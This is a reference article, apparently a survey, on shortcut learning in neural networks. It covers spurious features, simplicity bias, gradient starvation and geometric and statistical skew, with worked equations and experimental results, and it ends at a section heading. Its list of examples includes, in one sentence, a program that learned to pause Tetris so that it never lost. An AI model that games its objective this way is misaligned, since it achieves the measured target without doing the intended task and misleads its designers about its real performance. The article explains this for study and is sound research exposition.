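# Shortcut learning and spurious features: how well did "networks prefer easy features" predict them?

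## Shortcuts, inductive bias and what counts as a prediction

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning systems to settle on a rule that works on their training data but fails in other conditions, where the rule their designers intended would still work. Researchers study it mostly in neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs labelled examples through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that its answers match the labels more often. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and the designers often discover it only when they try the network on unusual inputs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance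 from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

A common explanation for shortcut learning is that networks prefer features that are easy to learn. "Prefer" here means that training ends at one kind of rule more often than at another. The explanation sounds right once a failure is known, but it is harder to establish whether it let anyone predict what a network would learn. Establishing that requires some vocabulary and a standard for what counts as a prediction.

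### Cows, camels and a hundred photographs

Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels using 100 photographs. In 95 of them, a cow stands on grass or a camel stands on sand. In the other 5, a cow stands on sand or a camel stands on grass. The table gives the accuracy of three rules the network might learn, assuming the animal is always recognisable.

| Rule | The 100 training photographs | New photographs, same mix | New photographs, every pairing reversed |
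|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Go by the animal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go by the background, but memorise the 5 exceptions | 100% | 95% | 0% |

A feature is any property of the input that a network can use to decide its answer, such as the colour of the ground or the outline of the animal. The outline is the core feature, the one the designers meant the network to use. The ground is a spurious feature, because it goes with the right answer in training but has no stable link to it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. A shortcut is the whole decision rule, so a network that goes by the ground is using a shortcut whether or not it has also memorised the exceptions. The reversed photographs that expose the shortcut are out of distribution,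 meaning they come from a different source or process than the training data.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than this. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that most authors treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as near synonyms. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. It proposes calling one feature a shortcut relative to another if the model wrongly relies on it more, which shows up on examples where the two conflict.

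The famous story of the cow and the camel is a thought experiment that Arjovsky and colleagues described in 2019. A year earlier, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had printed photographs of cows with the labels that a commercial image-tagging service gave them. The service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels included water and beach, and once "mammal", but never "cow". Beery and colleagues also tested a classifier on images of wild animals in the American Southwest, taken by automatic cameras at 20 fixed sites. It got 19% of images wrong at sites it had seen in training and 41% at new ones. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, so the rate at new sites was still more than double. Cropping removes most of the background, which suggests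 that something else that varies between sites, perhaps the lighting or the camera angle, caused some of the extra errors at new sites.

### Why the data cannot settle it

A feature's predictivity is how often it agrees with the label in a dataset. Here it is 95% for the ground and 100% for the animal, so on predictivity alone a learner should use the animal. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) makes the same point with an example where 80% of the cows stand on grass, and the exceptions are enough to show that grass is not what makes an animal a cow.

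Availability, which is how easily a given network can extract and use a feature regardless of how predictive it is, could tip the balance the other way. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes background colour as a very easy signal and says that relying on it "barely hurts the loss", the number that training minimises. Hermann and colleagues separated predictivity from availability in artificial data. They drew two hidden numbers for each example, one per feature, and multiplied one of them by a larger factor before mixing both into the input. The core feature matched the label 90% of the time and the shortcut feature 85%, yet when the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large, fully connected networks relied on it more than the statistics justified. Area had a similar effect in pictures, which is relevant to backgrounds because they usually cover more pixels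 than animals do. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, relied too much on the colour of the larger of two shapes even when the smaller one was the better guide.

In such experiments the experimenter sets a feature's availability. For example, *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) scales the background signal in its synthetic cows and camels to 100 times the animal signal. In real photographs, researchers have to measure availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes computing it from the network itself, as how well the labels that a feature would assign align with the network's neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output on another.

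Without the 5 exceptions, ground and animal each predict the label 100% of the time, so the training set can't distinguish between them. Geirhos and colleagues built a case of this kind with images of stars and moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the stars were also bigger. A network could therefore classify every training image correctly by shape, position or the number of white pixels, and do just as well on new images made the same way. A plain three-layer network learned position, and its accuracy dropped to chance when position no longer predicted the label. Nothing in the training images showed that shape was the intended feature, though people expect it to be.

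Putting the exceptions back does not fully fix this, because a big enough network can memorise them, as in the last row of the table. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) showed this in a simulation with 3,000 training examples. The spurious attribute matched the label in 90% of them, the core feature was much noisier than the spurious one, and the training procedure gave extra weight to the exceptions. Very large models fitted every training example but still got about 55% of new cases wrong in their worst group. The lowest error for that group, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit every training example.

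Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system learn one rule rather than others that fit the training data equally well. The idea goes back at least to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980. In 1995, Gordon and desJardins took up Mitchell's definition and distinguished representational bias, roughly which rules a system can express, from procedural bias, roughly how it searches among them. Because of representational bias, a rule that is easy for one network to learn may be impossible for another. In the stars and moons example, Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut, because it applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

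Sagawa and colleagues suggest a different bias for their large models, towards memorising as few examples as possible. In the cows and camels example, if every animal is clearly visible, the animal rule leaves nothing to memorise and the background rule leaves 5 photographs, so the bias favours the animal. If the animal is too small or blurred for the network to make out in 10 photographs, the animal rule leaves those 10 to memorise, and the bias favours the background, which still leaves only 5. The forecast therefore depends on how many of the animals the network can make out, which a forecaster would have to check.

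Geirhos and colleagues use "inductive bias" more broadly, counting the training data as part of it along with the architecture (how the network is wired), the loss and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). The narrower sense is better for judging forecasts, because if bias includes the data, every shortcut results from bias by definition, and attributing a shortcut to bias is uninformative.

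The first of two remaining complications is chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The networks scored equally well on held-out data but behaved differently under stress tests, and D'Amour and colleagues report that changing the seed alone can produce a different shortcut. Where the shortcut depends on the seed, a forecaster can at most predict how often networks will learn a given shortcut over many runs.

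The other complication is that some shortcuts are predictive enough that a network would learn them even without a preference for easy features. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture does not show, in which case the most accurate rule on that data has to use the ink.

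### Predicting a thing from its design

People usually predict what a machine will do from what it was built to do. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the design stance. It means reasoning from the functions of a thing's parts, ignoring what they are made of and assuming that nothing has broken. *True Believers* (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell from its setting when it will ring, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. A more exact prediction requires more detail about the design, such as the gears. The design stance works only for designed behaviour, and Dennett remarks that predicting what the clock would do if pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

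A neural network has a design in this sense, though an unusual one, because its makers design the training and not the rule the network learns. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) recommends a similar approach for language models, predicting their behaviour from the training task, the data and the architecture. The task alone is little help in predicting shortcuts, because "Label these photographs correctly" describes the animal rule and the background rule with memorised exceptions equally well. Unlike the clock in helium, a network that learns the shortcut has not broken down, because it achieves the low training error that the procedure was designed to produce. The remaining question is whether the shortcut can be predicted by considering the biases of the architecture and the optimizer as well as the stated training objective.

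### Three grades of forecast and three tests

Forecasts of shortcuts vary in how specific they are. Someone who looks over the 100 photographs before training could predict that the network will learn some shortcut. This is the least specific forecast, and it is fairly safe because shortcuts are so common. A more specific forecaster names the shortcut, predicting that the network will use the ground rather than the brightness of the sky or a photographer's watermark.

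For the highest grade, the forecaster also predicts how far the shortcut will dominate, for example that the network will label at least 80 of 100 reversed photographs by their background. If the count is 30, the forecaster identified the right shortcut but overestimated its strength. Strength also needs a baseline, because in a case like the surgical ink, even the best possible rule for the training data relies somewhat on the spurious feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure how much more a network relies on the shortcut feature than on the core feature, then subtract the same quantity for a statistically optimal classifier.

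A forecast of any grade also has to be a fair one, and there are three tests for that:

1. Its author wrote it before anyone had the result.
2. Somebody measured ease independently of the result.
3. Some outcome would have counted against it.

These grades and tests are this reference's own yardstick; the field has not agreed on one.

The cow example doesn't count as a prediction because it came after the result. The photographs of cows at the seaside came out a year before the thought experiment, and even in the thought experiment the researchers train the network, watch it fail and only later realise why. Philosophers disagree about whether timing matters in itself, but when a forecast is recorded before the result, nobody can have shaped the explanation to fit that result.

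The requirement about ease prevents circular reasoning. If the only evidence that the ground was easier than the animal is that the network used the ground, then saying "it used the easier feature" just restates the observation. A pixel count and the scaling factor in the synthetic cows are better measures of ease, because anyone can calculate them without knowing which rule the network will learn.

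On the last test, Dennett remarks that astrologers' predictions sometimes come true because they are so vague that almost any event can seem to confirm them. The thesis of Geirhos and colleagues that networks always learn the easiest possible solution risks the same vagueness on its own, since whichever feature a network picks can be called the easiest afterwards. They acknowledge that someone still has to work out what makes a solution easy. The hypothesis that a stronger signal draws a network towards a less predictive feature was easier to prove wrong. Hermann and colleagues also tested it on linear networks, where the effect was small.

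## The view that networks fail because they prefer easily learned features

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that many separately reported failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem. Their examples come from fields whose failures are seldom explained in the same way. One program learned to pause Tetris so that it never lost. BERT, a language model, did better than chance at picking the right side of an argument by detecting words such as "not". A hiring tool that Amazon trained on past decisions favoured men, and removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the tool could infer gender from details such as the name of a women's college. The paper also includes image classifiers that rely on texture, and it attributes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly in a way that completely changes a network's answer, at least partly to the same problem.

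Geirhos and colleagues explain these cases by analogy with the principle of least effort in linguistics, which says that speakers tend to economise, as when they shorten "airplane" to "plane". What takes little effort depends on the speaker's anatomy and experience. For a network, they say, it depends on all its inductive biases, among which they count the training data. The most common loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Large training steps favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier to memorise. Geirhos and colleagues add that researchers poorly understand how architecture and training interact and can make strong claims only for simple cases.

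Researchers have proposed several theories of what makes a solution easy to learn. Much of this work was meant to explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. This counts in the view's favour, because the theories were not designed to fit a list of shortcuts. If a bias towards simple rules explains why networks usually generalise, the same bias should cause errors whenever the simple rule is wrong.

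### Simple functions fill more of the weight space

When a network's weights are set at random, it may compute some functions from inputs to outputs more often than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, counted how often different functions came up in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs allow 128 input patterns, so there are 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38), and the network could express almost all of them.

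Some of those functions came up repeatedly in a sample of ten billion random networks, which would almost certainly not have happened if all the functions were equally likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted a curve to the counts that gives the most common function about 1% of all draws and implies probabilities spanning about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were simple, meaning that a compression program could greatly shorten each function's list of 128 outputs.

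To get from random networks to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assume that training is roughly equally likely to land on any of the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. A network is then more likely to learn a rule that occupies more of the weight space. In the cows and camels example without the 5 exceptions, networks should therefore learn the simpler of the ground and animal rules more often than the other.

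This mechanism is probabilistic, which fits the finding that a new random seed can produce a different shortcut. But the figure of 39 orders of magnitude is extrapolated from a very small network. Applying the argument to real photographs would also require a way to show that classifying by the ground is a simpler function of the pixels than classifying by the animal.

### Low frequencies come first

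Another mechanism is the order in which a network learns. A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as the input changes, and high frequency if it fluctuates rapidly. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one, so that leaving out the high-frequency waves produced a larger error.

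*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* also links this order to how precisely the weights must be set. When Rahaman and colleagues shifted the trained weights in random directions, the fast waves degraded much sooner than the slow ones. Fast waves therefore need finely tuned weights, and only a small share of the possible weight settings produce them. For two-layer networks, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) derives that learning time grows with the square of the frequency, so a wave twice as fast takes four times as long to learn. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the same bias in modern classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on the much larger ImageNet.

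The frequency of a function is different from the frequency of an image. Fine stripes are high-frequency image content, but the rule "stripes mean zebra" can be a slowly varying function. The texture bias of ImageNet classifiers is therefore not necessarily a counterexample. Still, networks seem to favor coarse image content in some settings. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks where texture is informative and found that networks relied on a few low-frequency components of the image, although the many high-frequency components were better predictors.

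Inputs such as photographs occupy only a thin, curved region of the space of all possible pixel values. Rahaman and colleagues report that high frequencies become easier to learn as the shape of that region becomes more complicated. To predict what a network will learn easily, a forecaster would therefore have to know something about the shape of the data as well as the function being learned.

### Gradient starvation

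Learning one feature first would do no harm if the network later learned the others, but gradient starvation may prevent this. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability and nearly zero when that probability is close to 1. The gradient of this loss determines how training changes the weights, and each example contributes to it in proportion to how far the correct label's probability falls short of 1. Early in training, every example contributes a lot, and the network's reliance on all the features that agree with the label grows, fastest for the strongest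 one. Once that feature alone brings the correct label's probability close to 1, the examples that contain it contribute almost nothing. The network's reliance on the weaker features then nearly stops growing, however well they predict the label.

Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens when two features differ in strength and partly share the same examples. The proof covers a simplified network whose output is linear in its weights, which approximates very wide networks well.

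The effect also appears in an example where two classes of points form interlocking crescents. A network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both the horizontal and the vertical position. Shifting the points slightly opens a narrow gap between the classes that a straight line can pass through. The network then uses only the horizontal position, and its boundary runs very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

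Another illustration is a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows, and learning chess would then not reduce the loss any further. For Pezeshki and colleagues, the problem is that the network then fails to learn chess, not that it learns the arrows.

Their remedy penalises very confident outputs, so that examples keep contributing to the gradient. They tried it on coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the group, and in only 10% of test images. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right and one with the penalty got 68.4%. When they removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, both networks scored 9.4%, so the penalised network had still learned colour as well as the digits.

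This result is good evidence for starvation but weaker evidence for a preference for easy features. Because of random label errors, the digit predicted the label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted it more reliably in training, so any sensible learner would have used colour. Pezeshki and colleagues also used the test images to help choose the penalty strength, and they warn readers to treat the scores as a probe rather than a fair comparison.

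### A worked example with two features

Logistic regression, which is in effect a network with a single layer, is simple enough to show the mechanism exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The large feature equals 3y and the small feature equals y, so each predicts the label perfectly. The model multiplies the features by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. Write m for this sum counted in favour of the correct label:

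m = 3w₁ + w₂

The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). Both weights start at zero and follow gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps:

dw₁/dt = 3 / (1 + e^m)

dw₂/dt = 1 / (1 + e^m)

The first weight always grows three times as fast as the second, so w₁ = 3w₂ throughout. The large feature contributes 3w₁ = 9w₂ to the output, and the small feature contributes w₂. The large feature's contribution is nine times as big because a feature's size multiplies both the growth rate of its weight and the weight itself when the network computes its output.

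The shared factor 1/(1 + e^m) produces the starvation. It starts at one half and shrinks as the model becomes confident, whichever feature made it so. Solving the equations gives these contributions at time t = 10:

| Contribution to the output | Trained on the small feature alone | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Small feature | 2.18 | 0.46 |
| Large feature | none | 4.11 |
| Total | 2.18 | 4.57 |

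The small feature is the same in both columns, but it has just over a fifth of the influence when the large one is present. If a test example reverses the large feature, the total becomes 0.46 − 4.11 = −3.65, and the model gives the wrong label a probability of about 97%.

The example shows only the effect of scale and early learning. A linear model trained to its optimum on noisy data need not favour the larger feature. Suppose the large feature matches the label 85% of the time, the small one 90%, and their errors are independent. At the start of training, the large feature's contribution still grows about eight times as fast. But at the optimum, each feature contributes the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is 1.73 for the large feature and 2.20 for the small one, so the model follows the small feature when the two disagree. Tripling the size of a feature divides its best weight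 by three, which leaves its contribution unchanged.

A researcher would find a shortcut in the noisy model only by stopping training early. This also fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that signal strength has a weak effect in linear networks. The view can explain a lasting preference for a less predictive feature only with a further condition, such as a nonlinear network or training that stops before the optimum.

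### Digits above, vehicles below

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration with nonlinear networks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They criticized earlier discussions for leaving "simple" vague and defined it by the boundary a feature needs to separate the classes. A feature is simple if one straight cut is enough, and more complex the more straight pieces the boundary requires. Anyone can count the pieces before training a network, so in their artificial data the measure of ease does not depend on the result.

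They then built a version with images. Each picture stacks a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection on a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other always pairs the digit 1 with a truck. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. Either half of a picture is enough to identify its class. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so a network can learn to tell the vehicles apart without the digits.

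Shah and colleagues tested which half of the picture a network used by replacing one half of each test picture with the same half from a random picture. They tried four standard image classifiers, including GoogLeNet. Randomizing the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while randomizing the vehicles didn't change their accuracy and left their confidence essentially the same. All four networks had learned the digits and ignored the vehicles.

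Later studies got the same result. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports two models that scored about 48% when the digits were random and at least 99.85% when the vehicles were random. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used all ten digits and all ten photograph classes, and the network relied mainly on the digits. The paper's theory predicts that when simple features are enough to classify the training set, a network loses even the traces of other features in its random starting weights.

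The digits in the stacked pictures are both perfectly predictive and easier to learn, so those pictures don't show that networks can favour an easy feature over a more predictive one. Shah and colleagues tested that with artificial data. The simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of many complex features, which needed boundaries of six pieces, allowed 100%. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%. Networks trained with it scored about 95% on new data, and randomising it reduced their accuracy to chance. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, higher than the simple feature allows, which suggests that they memorised most of the exceptions. This behaviour matches the third rule in the cows and camels table.

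This is the strongest single result for the view. Shah and colleagues measured how easy each feature was independently of which one the networks learned, and the networks used the easier feature even though it predicted the label less well. A search over training settings did not change this, and neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarial examples made networks use the complex features.

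The step from these results to real failures is less secure. Shah and colleagues say that it depends on the hypothesis that spurious features in real data are simple. Their example is swans and bears, which a network could separate by colour except for the polar bears. The experiments do not test this hypothesis, because the experimenters decided which feature would be simple. They also did not count boundary pieces for the photographs, but assumed that a digit is simpler than a vehicle. That is hard to dispute for 0 and 1, but it would be less obvious whether a texture is simpler than an outline.

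### Making a network use the vehicles

A reanalysis in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) shows that networks need not neglect the vehicles. Yunis trained a small fully connected network on the stacked pictures until it stopped improving. He then found the three directions in each layer's weights that most strongly affected the network's output, blocked them, and trained a new network from scratch without them. Each further round blocked three more.

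Yunis tested the networks by swapping in the other class's digit or vehicle. In the early rounds, as in the original experiment, swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong and swapping the vehicles changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles produced error rates above 70%. Pictures of the first layer's weights show detectors for whole digits in the first network and for finer and finer curves in later ones. Eventually little of the digit remained available, and the networks began to use the vehicle half.

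The result counts against the strongest reading of Shah and colleagues, that networks trained on such data can't be made to use the complex half. It supports the more careful reading, because networks again ignored the vehicles under ordinary training, and also under training with Muon, a newer optimizer that gives more weight to less prominent features. They used the vehicles only after Yunis had removed the easier options one by one, but errors on ordinary test pictures rose over the rounds.

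Yunis also checked whether the networks held information about the vehicles that their answers did not reveal. A simple classifier reading the middle layers told cars from trucks 65.1% of the time for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for late ones, against 50% for guessing. Yunis cautions that these figures probably overstate what the networks held, because the classifier was large enough to learn much of the distinction itself. The method did not carry over to larger image networks. A group trained this way scored 30.4% on a transfer test, against 29.8% for a group that differed only in their random starting weights.

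### When the harder feature wins

Other work identifies conditions, such as the choice of optimizer, under which training moves away from the easy feature without anyone blocking it. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare plain gradient descent with Adam, the usual choice for large language models. They prove that, on artificial data where the best boundary is bent, gradient descent learns a straight boundary and a simplified form of Adam learns a bent one. The simplified form uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, so a weak feature grows as fast as a strong one. In the worked example above, this would make the two weights equal and reduce the ratio of contributions from 9:1 to 3:1, so the large feature would still decide the answer, but by a smaller margin.

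Vasudeva and colleagues also found that Adam did better than gradient descent on six benchmarks with spurious features, including a version of the stacked pictures in which the digit predicted the correct label only 95% of the time. But Pezeshki and colleagues saw no benefit from Adam on their crescents, and Shah and colleagues found the same extreme bias with several optimizers. The difference may be that the easy feature fitted the training data perfectly in both of those experiments. When the easy feature has exceptions, the network keeps making errors that it can remove only by using the harder feature or memorising the exceptions.

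*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how gradient starvation, which protects a shortcut that fits every training example, can undermine one that a few examples contradict. Once the network has thoroughly learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it contribute little to the gradient, so most of the remaining gradient comes from those that contradict it. This can be enough to overcome simplicity bias in networks capable of learning the harder rule.

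The amount of training data also affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus, for each example, the extra bits needed to specify the label because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose the ground rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per photograph, while the animal rule takes 1,000 bits and needs no extra bits. The ground rule gives the shorter total description for fewer than 3,000 photographs, and the animal rule does for more than 3,000.

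When both rules are perfect, as with the digits and vehicles, neither needs extra bits to correct errors, so the simpler one takes fewer bits in total however much data there is. The theory also implies that, with still more data, a network may switch from the core feature to complicated clues about where each example came from, if those improve its predictions. Marty and colleagues tested the theory with coloured digits that also carried hidden watermarks, and report that networks changed features in the order the theory predicted.

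This version of the view is more precise because it gives conditions under which networks should not rely on the easy feature. Shah and colleagues' 95% feature is hard for it to explain. Their networks had enough data to learn the complex features perfectly and still did not switch to them, so the compression account would have to assign those features a very long description length.

### Simplicity bias in large image models

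Most of this evidence comes from small networks or artificial data. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured the bias in CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. They gradually blended one photograph into another, changing only the coarse content or only the fine detail, and recorded how much this changed the model's output. They measured simplicity bias as the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse changes to its sensitivity to fine ones.

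After further training on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101, which means ResNet-101 was more sensitive to fine detail than to coarse content. Before that training, Chang and colleagues had judged ResNet-101 to have a stronger bias than ResNet-50. The strength of the bias therefore varies widely between large models and can change with training. Anyone who wanted to predict a shortcut from the bias would have to measure it in the particular model, and the measure covers only one kind of simplicity.

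Chang and colleagues also adjusted the bias, for instance by making the ResNets' internal functions smoother. On shifted test data from iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, a slightly stronger bias raised ResNet-101's score from 27.5 to 30.9, and a further increase lowered it to 27.8. The vision transformer started with a stronger bias, and its average score on iWildCam was highest when that bias was slightly weakened. Strengthening the bias mostly helped the ResNets on shifted data, whereas it should have hurt them if simple features were usually the spurious ones.

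Adversarial examples fit the view better. As the bias grew stronger, ResNet-50's accuracy under one standard attack fell from 41% to 27%. Shah and colleagues had argued in 2020 that a network relying only on the simplest feature would be easy to fool this way, because an attacker has to change only that feature.

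## The view that the training data decides which feature wins

Another explanation is that shortcuts come from the training set. On this view, a network learns the ground because the ground matched the label in 95 of 100 photographs, and because of training choices such as the loss and the length of training. A general preference for easy features then adds little to the explanation. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes shortcuts in robot-control programs trained on many pooled datasets to too little variety within each dataset and too large a gap between datasets. For example, if each dataset showed a different task from a different camera angle, a program could identify the task from the angle.

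Earlier theories usually built some difficulty into the task. In some, the core feature was noisy, so even the most accurate rule had to use the spurious one. In others, including Shah and colleagues', the core feature was more complex than the spurious one. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) removed both difficulties and found that models still learned shortcuts.

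In their tasks, the core feature predicted the label perfectly, could be used with a linear boundary, and had the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature took only two values, was a separate input, and was unrelated to the core feature among examples of the same class. One task was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with an extra number representing background colour. In testing, this number always matched the wrong class. The more often it had matched the right class in training, the worse a linear classifier did in testing.

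A correlation between background and label does not by itself explain why a classifier uses the background. If every animal is equally easy to recognise, long training approaches a classifier that does not use the background, even when the background matches the label 95% of the time. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two further causes, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

### Geometric skew: a few exceptions are cheap to fit

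An example's margin, the sum m in the earlier worked example, is a linear classifier's output, signed so that positive values favour the correct label. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent gradually approaches the max-margin classifier. Of all the linear classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this one has the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

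A half-hidden camel gives a weak signal, which needs a large weight to reach a margin of 1. Large training sets are more likely to contain such hard examples. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 that the required norm grows with the number of examples, but they only suspect that rare, hard examples are the reason.

Suppose the animal signal is as weak as 0.5 in the hardest of the 95 ordinary photographs but never below 2 in the 5 exceptions. The exceptions are not easier as a rule, but 5 photographs are too few to be likely to include a very hard one. Let the ground signal be 1 when it points to the right label and −1 when it points to the wrong one. The weights on the animal (a) and the ground (g) must then satisfy two conditions:

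0.5a + g ≥ 1 for the hardest ordinary photograph

2a − g ≥ 1 for the hardest exception

A classifier that uses only the animal needs a = 2, so its norm is 2. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are a = 0.8 and g = 0.6, with a norm of 1. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the ground, even though the animal alone would be enough to classify every photograph correctly. If the hardest animal later appears on the wrong ground, its margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier mislabels it.

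The general result compares two norms. Let N_all be the norm needed to fit all the examples with the core feature alone, and N_min the norm needed to fit only the exceptions. For a spurious feature with values of 1 and −1, the max-margin weight g roughly satisfies:

1 − 2√(N_min / N_all) ≤ g ≤ N_all / N_min − 1

In the example, N_min is 0.5 and N_all is 2, so g must lie between 0 and 3. Nagarajan and colleagues say they did not try to make the bounds tight. The bounds are useful for showing the direction of the effect. As exceptions become rarer, N_min shrinks and the lower bound approaches 1. When exceptions are as common as ordinary examples, the two norms are similar and the upper bound approaches 0.

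Both norms can be computed without training on the spurious feature, so the ratio could support a real forecast. But computing them requires the core feature on its own, which researchers do not have for ordinary photographs. More data should also reduce the skew. In a toy model from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), the exceptions in a large enough sample are as hard as the ordinary examples.

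The geometric argument also covers a failure that a search for easy, predictive features would probably miss. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted 18,000 training photographs of cats and dogs, making about 20 greenish and the rest bluish, regardless of the animal. A ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly 20 percentage points or more when all the test photographs were greenish. Their explanation is that a network can identify the animal from the difference between the blue and green channels, which is a copy of the picture in bluish photographs and its negative in greenish ones. This works for all the training photographs except the 20 or so greenish ones. The explanation is informal and came after the result, but it fits their finding that the failure diminished when 10% of the training photographs were greenish.

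### Statistical skew: gradient descent is slow to drop the ground

Now suppose the animal signal is 1 in every photograph, so that there is no geometric skew. Early in training, each weight grows according to how well its feature matches the label on average, so the ground gains weight too. If the ground matches the label with probability p, and the loss for a margin m is e^(−m), which behaves much like cross-entropy, the weights at time t are:

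a = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) + ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

g = ½ [ln(1 + 2pt) − ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)]

For p = 0.95, this gives:

| Training time t | Weight on the animal | Weight on the ground | Ground relative to animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 11% |

The ground's weight never falls. The ratio of the ground's weight to the animal's shrinks only because the animal's weight keeps growing. That growth is logarithmic, so training a thousand times longer about halves the ratio. With p = 0.5, the ground's weight stays at zero throughout. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in any of their easy tasks without geometric skew, the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

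The skew causes no errors in this example, because the animal always outweighs the ground. At t = 1,000, the classifier would fail only if an animal on the wrong ground gave less than a quarter of its usual signal. Statistical skew can therefore explain why a network is fragile, but it explains less well why a network follows the background almost every time.

To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each training image, one in which the spurious feature matched the label and one in which it did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Because duplication adds no new images, it does not change the geometry or make the spurious feature easier to extract. Even so, networks trained on the ten-to-one set did worse when the spurious feature changed. This held for a fully connected network on handwritten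 digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The experiment is the cleanest evidence for the data view because it changed only how often the feature matched the label.

### Why larger models can rely more on spurious features

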